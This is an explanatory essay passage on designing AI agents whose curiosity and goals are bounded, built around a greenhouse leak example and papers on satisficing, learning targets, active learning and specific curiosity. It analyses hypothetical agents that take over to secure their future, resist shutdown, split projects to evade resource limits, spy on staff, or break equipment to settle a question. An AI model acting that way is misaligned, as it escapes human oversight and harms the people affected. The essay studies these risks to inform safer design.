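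Armstrong's argument establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that becoming a maximiser is usually an acceptable plan for a satisficer, and sometimes the only one, but not that a satisficer with other acceptable plans would prefer it. That isn't very reassuring, since the satisficer has no preference against it either. A satisficer could also leave its own code unchanged and build a separate maximiser to do the work, and that maximiser might continue after the satisficer was content.

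One commenter proposed that the agent should prefer plans that keep it satisfied. Armstrong had tried to design an agent like this and couldn't make it work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it will blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches the threshold, because its expected utility can't fall without new information. A capped agent has the same incentive to avoid checking the gauge again.

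### Choosing among acceptable plans

A satisficer is only as safe as the rule it uses to choose among plans that pass. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) distinguishes how good an option has to be from how confident the agent has to be that it is good enough. In the greenhouse, a designer could require an expected gain of 2.5 bits and 95% confidence in that estimate. The confidence requirement lets the agent stop checking whether its plan is adequate, but it doesn't make the agent choose the plan that uses less water.

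A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top few per cent of a set of ordinary actions. If the set consists of things human gardeners do, drastic plans should be rare in it, which partly answers Bostrom's worry about unintuitive methods.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) developed a more precise method in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user gives the agent a range of acceptable results, measured in several ways. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The algorithm works out which expected totals the agent can still achieve from each situation and chooses an action that keeps the target within reach. After each action, it calculates a new target for the remaining steps based on the result. This guarantees that the expected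 totals fall within the range. Many courses of action usually achieve this, so the agent can use separate safety criteria to choose the more conservative ones.

Unlike a satisficer's threshold, the range can have an upper end. If the greenhouse agent has to gain between 2.5 and 2.8 bits on average, the plan that uses less water passes and the plan that uses more, at 2.97 bits, fails. But the agent could still stay within the range by following the second plan with a probability of ten in eleven and doing nothing otherwise, which also averages 2.7 bits. The designer has to limit water use as well, and even that limit would apply to the average and not to every run.

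The guarantee also requires a complete model of a finite world in which the agent can always see its current situation and never returns to an earlier one. Information gain depends on the agent's beliefs, so a designer would have to treat those beliefs as part of the situation. This is possible for a few valves and a limited number of tests. A general learner in the real world has no such model, and its training may have given it goals that don't match the range its designers chose.

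### Time limits

Another way to make a goal smaller is to limit the time in which it counts. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for it to improve its own mind, develop new technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the delivery.

The example works until the milk arrives. The agent still can't be completely sure that it delivered the right thing, and it has nothing else to do, so it could start converting the Earth into computers to check. "As soon as possible" gives the agent a reason to start quickly but doesn't specify when it should stop. A curious agent that discounts the future has the same kind of goal. It wants its 3 bits early, and if it hasn't fully earned them, it keeps trying to earn the rest.

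A fixed deadline is better. If only information gained in the next hour counts, nothing the agent does after that can change its score. Grace notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make long-term investments in infrastructure or intelligence less valuable. An hour is too short for most such investments to be worthwhile. But like discounting, a deadline favours fast tests over slower ones that would do less harm.

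The deadline can also fail in the way Bostrom describes. The agent can never be entirely sure that its clock is right. If the hour is over, all its actions are equally good, so only the possibility that time remains affects its choice. An agent that cares about nothing else should therefore act as if the hour had not ended, however late it seems to be. This is an inference from Bostrom's argument, and it applies only to a deadline inside the agent's utility function, because a timer that cuts the power doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the time.

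A designer could also renew the cap, for example by letting the agent earn up to 3 bits every day. The agent would then lose future reward if it were shut down. Suppose it expects to work for another thousand days, with a 99% chance of earning its 3 bits on each of them. A drastic plan that raises today's chance to 99.9% adds only 0.027 bits to its expected reward. If the plan provoked people into shutting the agent down, it would lose nearly 3,000 bits. The plan is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 1 in 110,000 chance of a shutdown.

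But the same calculation makes lasting control more attractive. If the agent could take over the greenhouse permanently and raise its chance on all thousand days, it would gain 27 bits, which would be worth a risk of almost 1 in 110. A renewed cap discourages extreme measures for the sake of one day's learning, but it also gives the agent a reason to stay switched on and secure its future. A single fixed deadline doesn't have this disadvantage.

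### A resource allowance

A designer could instead limit the resources the agent uses. A simple rule, for example, could let it use no more than 1% of its resources on any one project. Unlike a cap, this limits the agent's methods, so it can rule out the resource-intensive plan directly.

A single project is difficult to define. An agent that wants to spend everything on the valve could divide the work into a hundred projects, such as one to test the pipes, another to test the gauge and another to check the first test. If each project may use 1% of whatever remains, a hundred of them use 63% of the total. The agent might also set up a second agent with its own allowance, or persuade people to do some of the work with their own money.

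The percentage causes a separate problem. Because the allowance depends on how much the agent has, a limit that designers meant to keep the agent small would reward it for acquiring more. For example, if an experiment needs a million litres of water and the agent controls ten million, the rule forbids the experiment, but the agent can make it permissible by getting control of another ninety million.

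Fixed amounts avoid this. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, commenters suggested limiting an AI to a fixed amount of energy and a fixed number of computing cycles to make its ten paperclips, barring it from touching anything outside a certain area, and accepting around 89% to 95% certainty. One of them also noted that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still expected the AI to be extremely hard to constrain. Another commenter wanted the energy limit to cover all activity under the AI's control, which is much harder to measure than the electricity one machine uses.

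The effect of a fixed budget also depends on whether the agent has any reason to leave some of it unused. Suppose the greenhouse agent may take twenty gauge readings and has a cap of 1 bit. Three agreeing readings leave it 99.86% sure, but each of the other seventeen still has some value and there is no penalty for taking it, so the agent takes them all. Extra gauge readings are harmless, but an agent with a budget large enough for a difficult scientific question could do considerable damage with the part it didn't need.

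Penalizing the agent for what it uses solves this problem, because it then stops when the penalty for the next reading exceeds the reading's value. But the penalty has to cover everything that people care about. If the agent is penalized for using water but not for invading privacy, it will save water by watching the staff. A hard limit is cruder, but it holds even if the designer has set the penalties badly. It therefore makes sense to use both, with a limit low enough that people could tolerate the agent using all of it in the worst possible way.

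## An agent that seeks information about one designated target

A cap limits how much information counts but lets the agent choose the subject. A designer can instead fix the subject, so that the greenhouse agent gets credit only for information about which valve is leaking.

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* to help agents learn from less data. Identifying a complex environment completely can take an enormous or even infinite number of bits, and an agent that collects them indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on irrelevant ones. They call this the "curse of curiosity". They also repeat a 1966 point by the decision theorist Ronald Howard. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same number of bits. The designer therefore has to tell the agent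 which bits matter.

### The target and the proxy

The learning target, written χ (the Greek letter chi), is the variable that the agent tries to find out about. In the greenhouse it is the number of the leaking valve, from 1 to 8. The agent's information gain is the fall in its uncertainty about this variable alone:

gain = H(χ | what the agent knew before) − H(χ | what it knows now)

KL-KSA, by contrast, has the whole environment as its target.

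The ceiling of H(χ), here 3 bits, also depends less on the rest of the environment than KL-KSA's does. A storeroom full of unknown switches would give KL-KSA far more to learn, but an agent that seeks information only about the leak could still gain at most 3 bits.

Lu and colleagues distinguish the target from the environment proxy, a simplified description of the world that determines what the agent tries to remember. The proxy usually has to be broader than the target. Suppose an agent wants to know which of two coins lands heads more often, and remembers only that it thinks either coin is equally likely to be the one. When the first coin lands heads, the agent can't tell how much to adjust that belief. The adjustment should be large if it has hardly tossed the coins, and very small if it has tossed each a thousand times.

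The greenhouse agent likewise has to remember past readings, the gauge's error rate and the layout of the pipes. Restricting what an agent seeks therefore doesn't restrict what it stores to the same degree.

According to Lu and colleagues, a good target takes few bits to learn and lets an agent that knows it act almost as well as possible. Their agents seek information only because it helps them earn reward, so strictly speaking they have no curiosity objective. But a designer could turn the formula above into such an objective by rewarding the agent for each bit it gains about χ.

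### Weighing information against its cost

An agent that also wants reward has to decide which bits are worth their cost. Lu and colleagues measure this with the information ratio, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had introduced earlier:

Γ = (expected shortfall)² / (expected information gain about χ)

The shortfall is the reward the agent gives up compared with an agent that already knows the target. Information-directed sampling chooses the action with the lowest ratio at each step. Sometimes a random mixture of actions has a lower ratio than any single action, but the agent never needs to mix more than two.

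Suppose the greenhouse agent's shortfall is 4 units of reward when it shuts four valves and 1 unit when it shuts one. The four-valve test gives 1 bit of information, so its ratio is 16. The one-valve test gives 0.54 bits, so its ratio is 1.8. The agent chooses the one-valve test because its ratio is lower, even though it reveals less. If the shortfalls were instead 1 unit for four valves and 0.9 for one, the ratios would be 1 and 1.5, and the agent would shut four valves.

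The ratio also leads to a limit on the total shortfall over an agent's life:

total shortfall ≤ √(I(χ; E) × sum of the ratios) + total shortfall of an agent that knows χ from the start

Here I(χ; E) is the number of bits about the environment E that the agent needs to learn the target. A target that requires fewer bits makes the first term smaller but usually makes the second larger, because the answer is less useful.

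An agent using information-directed sampling stops exploring once it is certain that some action is best, because that action has no shortfall, so its ratio is zero and the agent always takes it. Lu and colleagues treat this as a flaw. In one of their test environments, an agent moved along a chain of states towards a final state that would reveal where the reward was. Just before the end it turned aside, because it was sure that another action was at least as good for immediate reward. They added a small constant to the squared shortfall, which keeps informative actions attractive even when the agent knows the best immediate action. This made learning much faster, but it also weakened a limit on exploration that a safety-minded designer might have wanted to keep.

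### A rougher answer takes fewer bits

A learning target can require much less information if the agent accepts a slightly worse answer. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine whose arms pay different amounts on average. Theirs has 5,000 arms, and each arm's average payout is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every arm is equally likely to be the best, so identifying the best one takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3, bits of information.

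The designer can instead ask for the first arm that is good enough:

χ = the first arm whose average payout is within ε of the best

If each arm has a probability p of being this good, the entropy of the target is at most 1.44 + log₂(1/p) bits. For this machine, the entropy is about 8 bits when ε is 0.01, 5.7 bits when ε is 0.05 and 4.7 bits when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0.1, an agent that knows the target loses about 0.05 per pull on average, or 50 over 1,000 pulls. An agent that pulls arms at random would lose about 500.

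Thompson sampling is the standard method for such problems. At each step, the agent draws one possible set of payouts from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest payout in that set. With thousands of arms, some untested arm nearly always looks best, so the agent keeps trying new ones. Satisficing Thompson sampling instead pulls the first arm on the list whose payout in the drawn set is within ε of the highest, so the agent is more likely to return to a good arm near the start of the list.

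Lu and colleagues ran the satisficing agent for 1,000 steps and averaged its total shortfall over 200 simulations. When ε was zero, the agent did exactly as well as ordinary Thompson sampling. As ε increased, the target's entropy fell quickly. The shortfall also fell at first, but it rose again once the target was so rough that the agent settled for arms that were too poor.

This works because the machine has many good arms. Lu and colleagues note that if one arm pays 1 and all the others pay nothing, the agent can do no better than try every arm. Finding the one leaking valve among eight is a similar problem, since the other seven are all equally wrong.

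The designer may still be able to ask a less precise question. If the valves are in four pairs and a plumber can replace a whole pair, the agent only needs to know which pair contains the leak, which takes 2 bits instead of 3. This gives the agent less reason to look for further evidence, so it makes sense to ask the least precise question whose answer would still be useful.

### When the agent chooses its own question

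The designer may not know the environment well enough to choose a good target. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the agent calculate its own target. They use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to calculate how much a message can be compressed if the receiver tolerates some errors. For example, identifying the leaking valve with certainty takes 3 bits, but in principle 2.25 bits are enough to identify it correctly 90% of the time.

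Their agent looks for a target action Ã that minimises

I(E; Ã) + β × expected (best action's reward − target action's reward)²

The first term is the number of bits the agent needs to identify the target action. The designer sets β, which determines how much a loss of reward matters compared with a bit.

Suppose the greenhouse agent can choose between three targets. Identifying the exact valve takes 3 bits and loses no reward. Identifying the right pair takes 2 bits and loses 0.5 units of reward, because the agent shuts off a healthy valve as well. Shutting off all eight valves takes no information but loses 2 units.

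| Target | Bits | Squared loss | Score when β = 0.4 | Score when β = 2 | Score when β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact valve | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pair of valves | 2 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Shut off everything | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 8 | 40 |

The agent chooses the option with the lowest score, so it shuts off everything when β is 0.4, looks for the pair when β is 2 and looks for the exact valve when β is 10. An agent with a small β asks few questions, but it may do damage because it never learns enough to act carefully.

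Real problems have too many possible targets to compare one by one. Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm therefore draws 64 possible worlds from the agent's beliefs at each step. It starts by giving every action the same probability in every world, and then repeats two calculations up to 100 times:

q(a) = average of p(a | world) over the worlds

p(a | world) ∝ q(a) × exp(−β × squared loss from a in that world)

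The first step finds how common each action is across all the worlds. The second step gives more probability, in each world, to actions that are both common and nearly as good as that world's best action. An action that works tolerably in every world therefore gains probability, since the agent can choose it without knowing which world is real. The agent then picks one of the worlds at random and draws an action from that world's probabilities. After seeing the result, it updates its beliefs and calculates a new target.

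Arumugam and Van Roy tested this method on bandits with up to 250 arms, with ten runs for each setting. When β was close to zero, the agent behaved almost randomly, and when β was very large, it behaved like ordinary Thompson sampling. With some values in between, it found the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling, and with smaller values it settled on a merely good arm in less time than finding the best would take. They also tried adjusting β during learning on bandits with 50 arms. This helped considerably when rewards were binary, but only slightly when they varied continuously.

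Their follow-up, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), combines self-chosen targets with information-directed sampling. One version of the combined method found optimal policies more efficiently than information-directed sampling alone.

In these methods the agent also chooses the question. The designer still supplies the reward function and β, but the reward determines which facts are worth knowing. If the greenhouse agent's reward is healthy plants, the most useful fact that takes few bits to learn might be when the staff leave for the day. Even β is hard to set safely because the loss is squared. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by a hundred, which makes the agent far more inquisitive.

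Arumugam and Van Roy proved that even as the target changes, the total information the agent expects to gain about its targets is at most what it needed at the start to identify the best action. Like a cap, this limits the amount of information but not its subject. The limit could also be very high in a broad job such as running a whole greenhouse, where the best course of action might depend on a vast number of facts.

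*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension to tasks in which actions have delayed effects. The target is then a simplified model of the environment. A designer can limit how many bits of information this model takes from the real environment, and the method looks for the model that predicts future reward most accurately within that limit.

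Designers have good engineering reasons to let an agent's target change. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent with limited memory that moves to another country and should forget details of its old home to make room for details of the new one. A designer who wants to restrict an agent's curiosity for safety still has a reason to keep the target fixed, even though the agent will sometimes learn less efficiently.

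### Scoring data by the predictions it improves

Researchers in active learning have the same problem. An active learning algorithm chooses which examples people should label for it, and tries to learn as much as possible from a limited number of labels. A common method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), scores an example x by how much its label y should reveal about all the model's parameters θ:

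BALD(x) = I(θ; y | x)

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that much of this information may be useless. They propose expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, which scores an example by how much its label should reveal about the labels of the cases the user cares about:

EPIG(x) = average over target cases x* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

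Here y* is the unknown label of a target case. The name EPIG appeared earlier in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), which traces the idea to David MacKay's 1992 work.

The two scores can differ enormously. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider a model of an unknown curve in which measuring one point gives almost no information about distant points. The user cares only about the curve between 0 and 1. If the algorithm measures M points at M, 2M, 3M and so on, the information gained about the parameters grows without limit as M increases, while the information gained about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

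In the first experiment, the algorithms could choose 50 examples to label from a pool of 100,000. Over 100 runs, BALD did much worse than random selection because it kept selecting extreme and irrelevant examples, while EPIG did well. On three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG matched or beat BALD.

In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained images of all ten digits in equal numbers. EPIG's advantage over BALD was larger here than in two other digit tests, where all ten digits mattered. This supports restricting the target when most of the available data is irrelevant. However, EPIG still did well with a random sample of the pool in place of a description of the target cases, so some of its advantage must come from selecting typical cases.

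*Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) reports that EPIG clearly beat random selection in cases where BALD did not. EPIG was also less sensitive to changes in the model.

More recent methods give users more ways to specify a target. *ALINE* (2025) trains a data-gathering policy that can pursue any target from a user-specified set, including both parameters and predictions. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) seeks information about the effects of a treatment, and *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar score to decide which pairs of outcomes to ask clinicians to compare. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) points out that BALD and EPIG treat all outcomes alike, and lets the user weight some outcomes more heavily than others. In the greenhouse, a designer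 could give more weight to predicting a large leak correctly than a small one.

*When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to a large pretrained model for tabular data, without retraining it. For each candidate example, the method adds each possible label in turn to the model's input and measures how the predictions for the target cases change. This suggests that a target restriction doesn't require a hand-written list of hypotheses and can work with a fairly general learner, as long as the user can specify the target cases. It's much harder to specify a target such as "the leak" for an agent that has to recognise the subject in raw sensory input.

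### Information correlated with the target

The greenhouse agent ignores the noisy screen because the pixels are unrelated to the leak. But it values anything correlated with the leak, including information people would rather it didn't have.

Suppose the staff keep a private maintenance log that names the right valve 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random. Reading the log gives the agent 1.72 bits, more than the 1 bit from shutting four valves. Recording the staff's lunchtime conversations can also help if someone might mention the leak. If there is a 20% chance that someone will correctly name the valve, and silence reveals nothing, a recording gives an expected 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 bits, slightly more than the 0.54 bits from shutting one valve.

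The agent is scored only on what a recording reveals about its target. If the target is a valve, an hour of private conversation that includes one sentence about the valve scores the same as that sentence alone, so the agent has no reason to record less.

A filter that lets through only data about the valves would not fully replace a target. Bickford Smith and colleagues make this point about active learning, where an example that looks unlike the target cases can still share important features with them and reveal a lot about their labels. They also describe using EPIG when privacy rules prevent anyone from labelling the target cases, so the algorithm learns about them by collecting labels for other cases. This may protect the people concerned from direct questions, but it also means that an agent can find out about someone without examining that person's records.

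Experiments by Lu and colleagues show how strongly a good information-seeker can favour indirect evidence. In one bandit problem, only one arm gave a reward, and the agent could also use probes that each tested half the remaining arms at once. A probe could never be the best action in itself, so Thompson sampling never used one. Information-directed sampling did use them and had far lower losses with 128 arms, where seven probes are enough to find the rewarding arm.

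Another bandit had a special action that gave no reward but revealed which arm did. An agent using a simplified measure of information about rewards ignored this action, because the measure did not count what the action revealed. When the researchers broadened the learning target to include the revealing observation, the agent took the special action and solved the problem quickly. A crude measure of information can therefore keep an agent from seeking indirect evidence, but this isn't a dependable safeguard, because engineers have good reason to improve the measure.

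The agent may also want information that reveals nothing about the leak on its own. Suppose there is an even chance that valve 3 is leaking, and the agent has an otherwise perfect gauge with an even chance of having been wired backwards. Neither a gauge reading nor a wiring diagram alone reveals anything about the leak, but together they show for certain whether the valve is leaking. A designer who checked each source separately would conclude that neither was relevant to the leak, but an agent that plans two steps ahead would want both.

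Better instruments are valuable for a similar reason. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, a gauge that is wrong 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits per reading, and one that is wrong 1% of the time gives 0.92. Buying the better gauge reveals nothing about the valve but makes the next reading more informative, so an agent that looks only one step ahead sees no value in the purchase. Lu and colleagues design agents that can give up reward now to obtain information later, because many tasks require it. But an agent that plans this way may also value money, computing power and access to locked rooms.

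The target's small size limits the agent's incentive to snoop to some extent. All the sources together can provide at most 3 bits, so once three reliable tests have identified the valve, the log and the recordings are worth nothing to the agent. A designer can therefore reduce the incentive by giving the agent accurate tests that are easy to run. This protection is weaker if the gauge is unreliable, because some uncertainty always remains and any correlated source could reduce it.

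A designer could also subtract something from the agent's score for information about protected subjects:

score = information about the leak − λ × information about the staff

If the maintenance log contains 1.72 bits about the leak and 50 bits about the staff, the agent reads it only when λ is below about 0.034. The penalty would at least give the agent a reason to look for the one relevant line. But the designer now has to define a second variable correctly, and harmless-looking data such as door records can be correlated with that variable too. It's simpler to forbid the agent to use the log or the recordings, but the ban covers only the sources the designer thought of.

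The wording of the question also matters. Lu and colleagues define the target as a function of a fixed environment, so the agent can discover the answer but can't change it. If the designer instead asks whether valve 3 will be leaking tonight, the agent can become certain of the answer by breaking the valve. Asking whether valve 3 was leaking at nine this morning, before the agent started work, removes the incentive to break it.

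## Curiosity that ends when its question is answered

An agent with a fixed learning target has only one question to answer, while people keep finding new ones. Someone who wonders what caused a stain on the ceiling stops wondering once they find out, and an hour later is curious about something else. An artificial agent could work the same way, with a stopping condition for each question. It could then keep learning after its first answer, but it may have no built-in limit on how many questions it pursues.

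### Specific curiosity

In 1960 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom or find stimulation. He later wrote that exploring out of boredom seemed to have quite different causes from curiosity. In 1994 the behavioral economist George Loewenstein described specific curiosity as "the desire for a particular piece of information". In his account, it begins when people focus on a gap between what they know and what they want to know.

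In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) used this research to specify how a curious machine should behave. They argue that the machine needs some idea of the thing it doesn't know. The greenhouse agent, for example, can think about "the leaking valve" before it knows which of the eight valves is leaking.

They also distinguish the situation that raises a question from the one that answers it. An agent might see a puddle and wonder which valve is leaking, then find out when valve 3 closes and a pipe stops dripping. If the puddle had been enough to identify the valve, the agent would not have become curious.

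The five properties are:

- Directedness: a curious learner takes actions aimed at finding the answer.
- Cessation when satisfied: once the learner has the answer, it stops seeking it.
- Voluntary exposure: the learner looks for situations that will make it curious, as people do when they buy mystery novels.
- Transience: curiosity also ends when something distracts the learner.
- Coherent long-term learning: the learner prefers questions that connect to what it already knows.

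Cessation and transience each end one episode of curiosity, while voluntary exposure leads the learner to the next one. Transience matters because a learner that couldn't give up on a question it can never answer might never do anything else. Ady and colleagues give the example of the location of the nearest teapot orbiting the Earth.

### What happens when people get an answer

It seems obvious that people stop being curious about a question once they know the answer, and perhaps for this reason few researchers have tested it. Ady and colleagues name one notable exception, an experiment reported in *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence* (Wiggin, Reimann and Jain, 2019). In that experiment, 193 students looked at 15 blurred pictures and guessed what each one was. After each guess, one group saw the picture in focus. The other group instead rated how curious they were to find out what it was.

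All the students then responded to ten statements such as "I feel curious" on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who had seen the answers averaged 2.23, and those who hadn't averaged 2.42. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.3 standard deviations.

The experiment suggests that people can get 15 answers in a row and still feel almost as curious as people who got none. It doesn't show that curiosity about a picture mostly remains after the answer, because the questionnaire measured how curious the students felt in general. A student who had lost all interest in the pictures could still score highly. Asking only one group to rate their curiosity may also have affected the result.

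The same paper reports that unsatisfied curiosity makes people want other rewards. In the picture experiment, the researchers then gave each student ten chocolates. Among students who had just watched a trailer for *Schindler's List*, those without answers ate 6.6 chocolates on average and those with answers ate 4.4. After a trailer for *Ocean's Eleven*, which the researchers expected to satisfy the desire for rewards, both groups averaged 4.4.

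If this effect were real, leaving someone's curiosity unsatisfied could have side effects, but the evidence for it is weak. In *Data Replicada #4* (2020), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated another of the paper's experiments with 3,007 people, who chose between a luxury gym and an ordinary one. Curiosity made people favour the luxury gym only when the researchers used the original instructions, which told the curious group to put themselves in an exploratory state before choosing. In an *Erratum* (2020), Wiggin and colleagues acknowledged that these instructions may have influenced their result. The picture experiment had different instructions, so this problem doesn't affect it.

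Curiosity about one question may also carry over to the next. Ady and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Greta Fastrich and Kou Murayama gave people a series of trivia questions. People were more likely to be curious about a question if they had been curious about the one before it, whether or not they had seen the earlier answer. Fastrich and Murayama concluded that curiosity can persist after an answer and transfer to something else. Ady and colleagues think the first curiosity ends but leaves people ready to become curious again.

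Answering a question is also different from feeling done with a subject. Murayama and colleagues use the term "knowledge satiation" for the feeling of completely understanding a topic. Answering one question rarely produces this feeling and may do the opposite. Another study cited by Ady and colleagues found that learning more about a subject slightly increased people's interest in it. After gaining 3 bits of information, the greenhouse agent could stop wondering which valve leaks and then become curious about pumps, water pressure and the history of plumbing.

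### How the algorithm works

Ady and colleagues built a small agent with the first three properties: directedness, cessation when satisfied and voluntary exposure. It lives on a grid and occupies one square at a time. The grid contains no rewards. The agent has a lasting value function V, which represents its long-term preferences, and a temporary one, V_c, which matters only while it is curious. Both start at zero everywhere. At each step, the program does the following:

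1. If the agent's square is one that triggers curiosity, the program picks a target square, where the answer will be. It gives a reward of 0 to moves that start from the target and −1 to all other moves, and uses these rewards to calculate V_c for every square.
2. If the agent has a target, it moves to the neighbouring square with the highest V_c. If it has no target, it usually makes the move with the highest V, but 20% of the time it chooses at random.
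3. The program updates V for the square that the agent was on before the move.
4. If the agent has reached the target, the program deletes the target and resets V_c to zero everywhere.

The negative rewards represent the discomfort of not knowing. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, so V_c is 0 at the target and −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −3.44 at one, two, three and four steps away. The agent reaches the target by always moving to a higher value, and nothing keeps it there once it arrives. Unlike an entropy threshold, this stopping condition depends on where the agent is, not on its remaining uncertainty.

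The update in the third step is

change in V(x) = α × [R + γV(x′) − V(x) − V_c(x)]

Here x is the old square, x′ is the new one and R is the reward from the environment, which is always zero. The step size α is 0.01 and the discount γ is 0.9. Without the last term, this is temporal-difference learning, a standard method that moves the value of a situation slightly towards the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

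Ady and colleagues added the last term. V_c is negative while the agent is curious, so subtracting it raises V. If the target is four steps from the trigger, the first visit raises the trigger's lasting value by 0.01 × 3.44, or about 0.034. The next three squares on the route gain about 0.027, 0.019 and 0.010. The target gains nothing, because the program erases V_c before it updates that square.

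The agent therefore learns to value the place where it became curious more than the place where it found the answer. The researchers write that they chose this rule more from intuition than from theory. They wanted curiosity to have a lasting effect on the agent's preferences without causing the agent to keep returning to old answers.

### A lasting preference for questions

The main experiment used an 11 × 11 grid. The agent could stay still or move left, right, straight up or diagonally up, but never down. If it moved off the top, it reappeared in the middle of the bottom row. The central square always triggered curiosity, and each time the program put the target at random on one of nine squares in the second row from the top. Ady and colleagues compare the central square to a bookshop, where each visit can start a new story with a different ending. They ran 30 trials of 5,000 steps each.

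The agent went straight to each target and then stopped seeking it. At first, it wandered at random after each answer. When it happened to step onto the trigger from a neighboring square, that square also gained a little value, about 0.0003 the first time. Over many visits, these gains formed a path from the bottom of the grid to the trigger, and the agent learned to follow it. By the end, the trigger had the highest value on the grid, while the values of the target squares had stayed close to zero.

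This preference doesn't fade as the agent gets more answers. Each visit moves the trigger's value 1% of the way towards the sum of 3.44 and 90% of the next square's value. No value on this grid can fall below zero, so after a hundred visits the trigger is worth more than 2, and further visits cannot bring it back to zero. The agent learned this preference without any reward from its environment, so limiting that reward would not have limited its curiosity.

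Satisfaction after each question doesn't limit curiosity overall. If every question is like the one about the eight valves, an agent that answers N of them gains 3N bits, and N can grow for as long as the agent runs. On this grid, the shortest trip from the trigger to a target and back takes 11 moves, so an agent that never wandered could answer about 450 questions in 5,000 steps.

Ady and colleagues wanted this behaviour because they expected it to lead agents to useful things to learn. "We want our machine agents to seek curiosity," they write. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, 2022), a shorter paper on the same project, also describes an agent that learns to seek out situations that make it curious. This aim is reasonable for researchers who want an agent to keep learning, but it's a poor fit for a designer who relies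 on satisfaction as a safety limit.

People don't always choose to be made curious. In four experiments that Ady and colleagues discuss, most participants declined an offer to be teased with missing information and then told the answer. Ady and colleagues suggest that people may learn to seek out curiosity through repeated experience with a particular kind of puzzle, as the agent in their paper learns to seek out its trigger. If so, a new agent could seem uninterested in further questions and become interested later.

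The update rule could also favour questions that are hard to answer. A question whose answer is four steps away adds 3.44 to the value that the trigger moves towards, one whose answer is 20 steps away adds 8.78, and the limit is 10. An agent with a choice of triggers might prefer those with more distant answers. An agent in the real world could also create its own questions. If the greenhouse agent learned to value the pump room because leaks there made it curious, it would have a reason to neglect the pumps. Ady and colleagues didn't test either possibility, and their agent had only one trigger, which it couldn't change.

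### Larger grids

Ady and colleagues also tried a wide grid with 101 columns and a tall one with 101 rows, again with 30 trials of 5,000 steps for each version. At the end of every trial, the trigger still had the highest value of any square. But even with a strong preference for the trigger, the agent didn't always return to it.

The agent also learned to value the squares it crossed on its way to an answer, and in the larger grids it could get stuck among them. This was worst in a version of the wide grid where an agent that left the top reappeared at the bottom in the same column rather than in the middle. In one of those trials, the agent visited the trigger only twice, then spent most of its time in an area to the left that it had crossed while looking for an answer.

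The agent unlearns such a habit slowly. When it is no longer curious and moves between squares of equal value, each visit lowers a square's value by only 0.1%, so halving the value takes about 700 visits. In the tall grid, the agent learned the path faster when the trigger was near the bottom, where it reappeared after each trip, than when it was halfway up.

These agents asked fewer questions because they couldn't find their way back to the trigger. A more capable agent would remember where it was and plan a route to it, so this isn't a dependable limit.

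### Removing one property at a time

Ady and colleagues removed the parts of the algorithm one at a time and repeated the main experiment to find out what each part contributed.

| Part removed | What the agent did | Average number of targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | Followed arbitrary loops | 1.2 |
| Cessation when satisfied | Stayed at its first target | 1 |
| Voluntary exposure | Went to targets, but returned to the trigger only by chance | 54.2 |

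Without a stopping condition, the agent reached one target and spent the other 4,996 steps of the trial there. The stopping condition prevents this fixation and frees the agent to look for more answers. In this experiment, the agent with the condition answered far more questions than the agent without it.

When voluntary exposure was removed by deleting V_c from the update rule, the agent developed no lasting preferences. It still went straight to the answer whenever it landed on the trigger by chance, but it reached far fewer targets than the complete agent. This confirms that V_c causes the preference for the trigger. A designer could therefore delete V_c to keep satisfaction without a growing preference for seeking questions. But even this agent answered about one question every 92 steps, and it would have continued for as long as it ran. To limit the total, the designer would also have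 to control how many questions the agent encounters, for example by letting only people set them.

Without directedness, the agent became curious but made no effort to find the answer. In nearly half of the trials it never reached a target, so its curiosity didn't end and the update rule kept adding value to whichever squares it visited. Ady and colleagues compare this to wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal and neglects what the signal should measure.

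The complete agent could have a similar problem with a question it cannot answer. If the program chose a target the agent could not reach, V_c would be −10 everywhere and the agent would stay curious forever, gaining value wherever it went. Transience would prevent this, but Ady and colleagues left it for later work.

They also tested whether the preference depends on making curiosity unpleasant. When they removed the discomfort without replacing it, the agent wandered at random. When they replaced it with positive values that were highest at the target, and added these in the update rule, the agent behaved much as before. Given the same random numbers, it made the same moves as the original agent for 1,071 steps. The preference depends on curiosity raising the lasting value of the places where the agent is curious, whether the temporary values are positive or negative.

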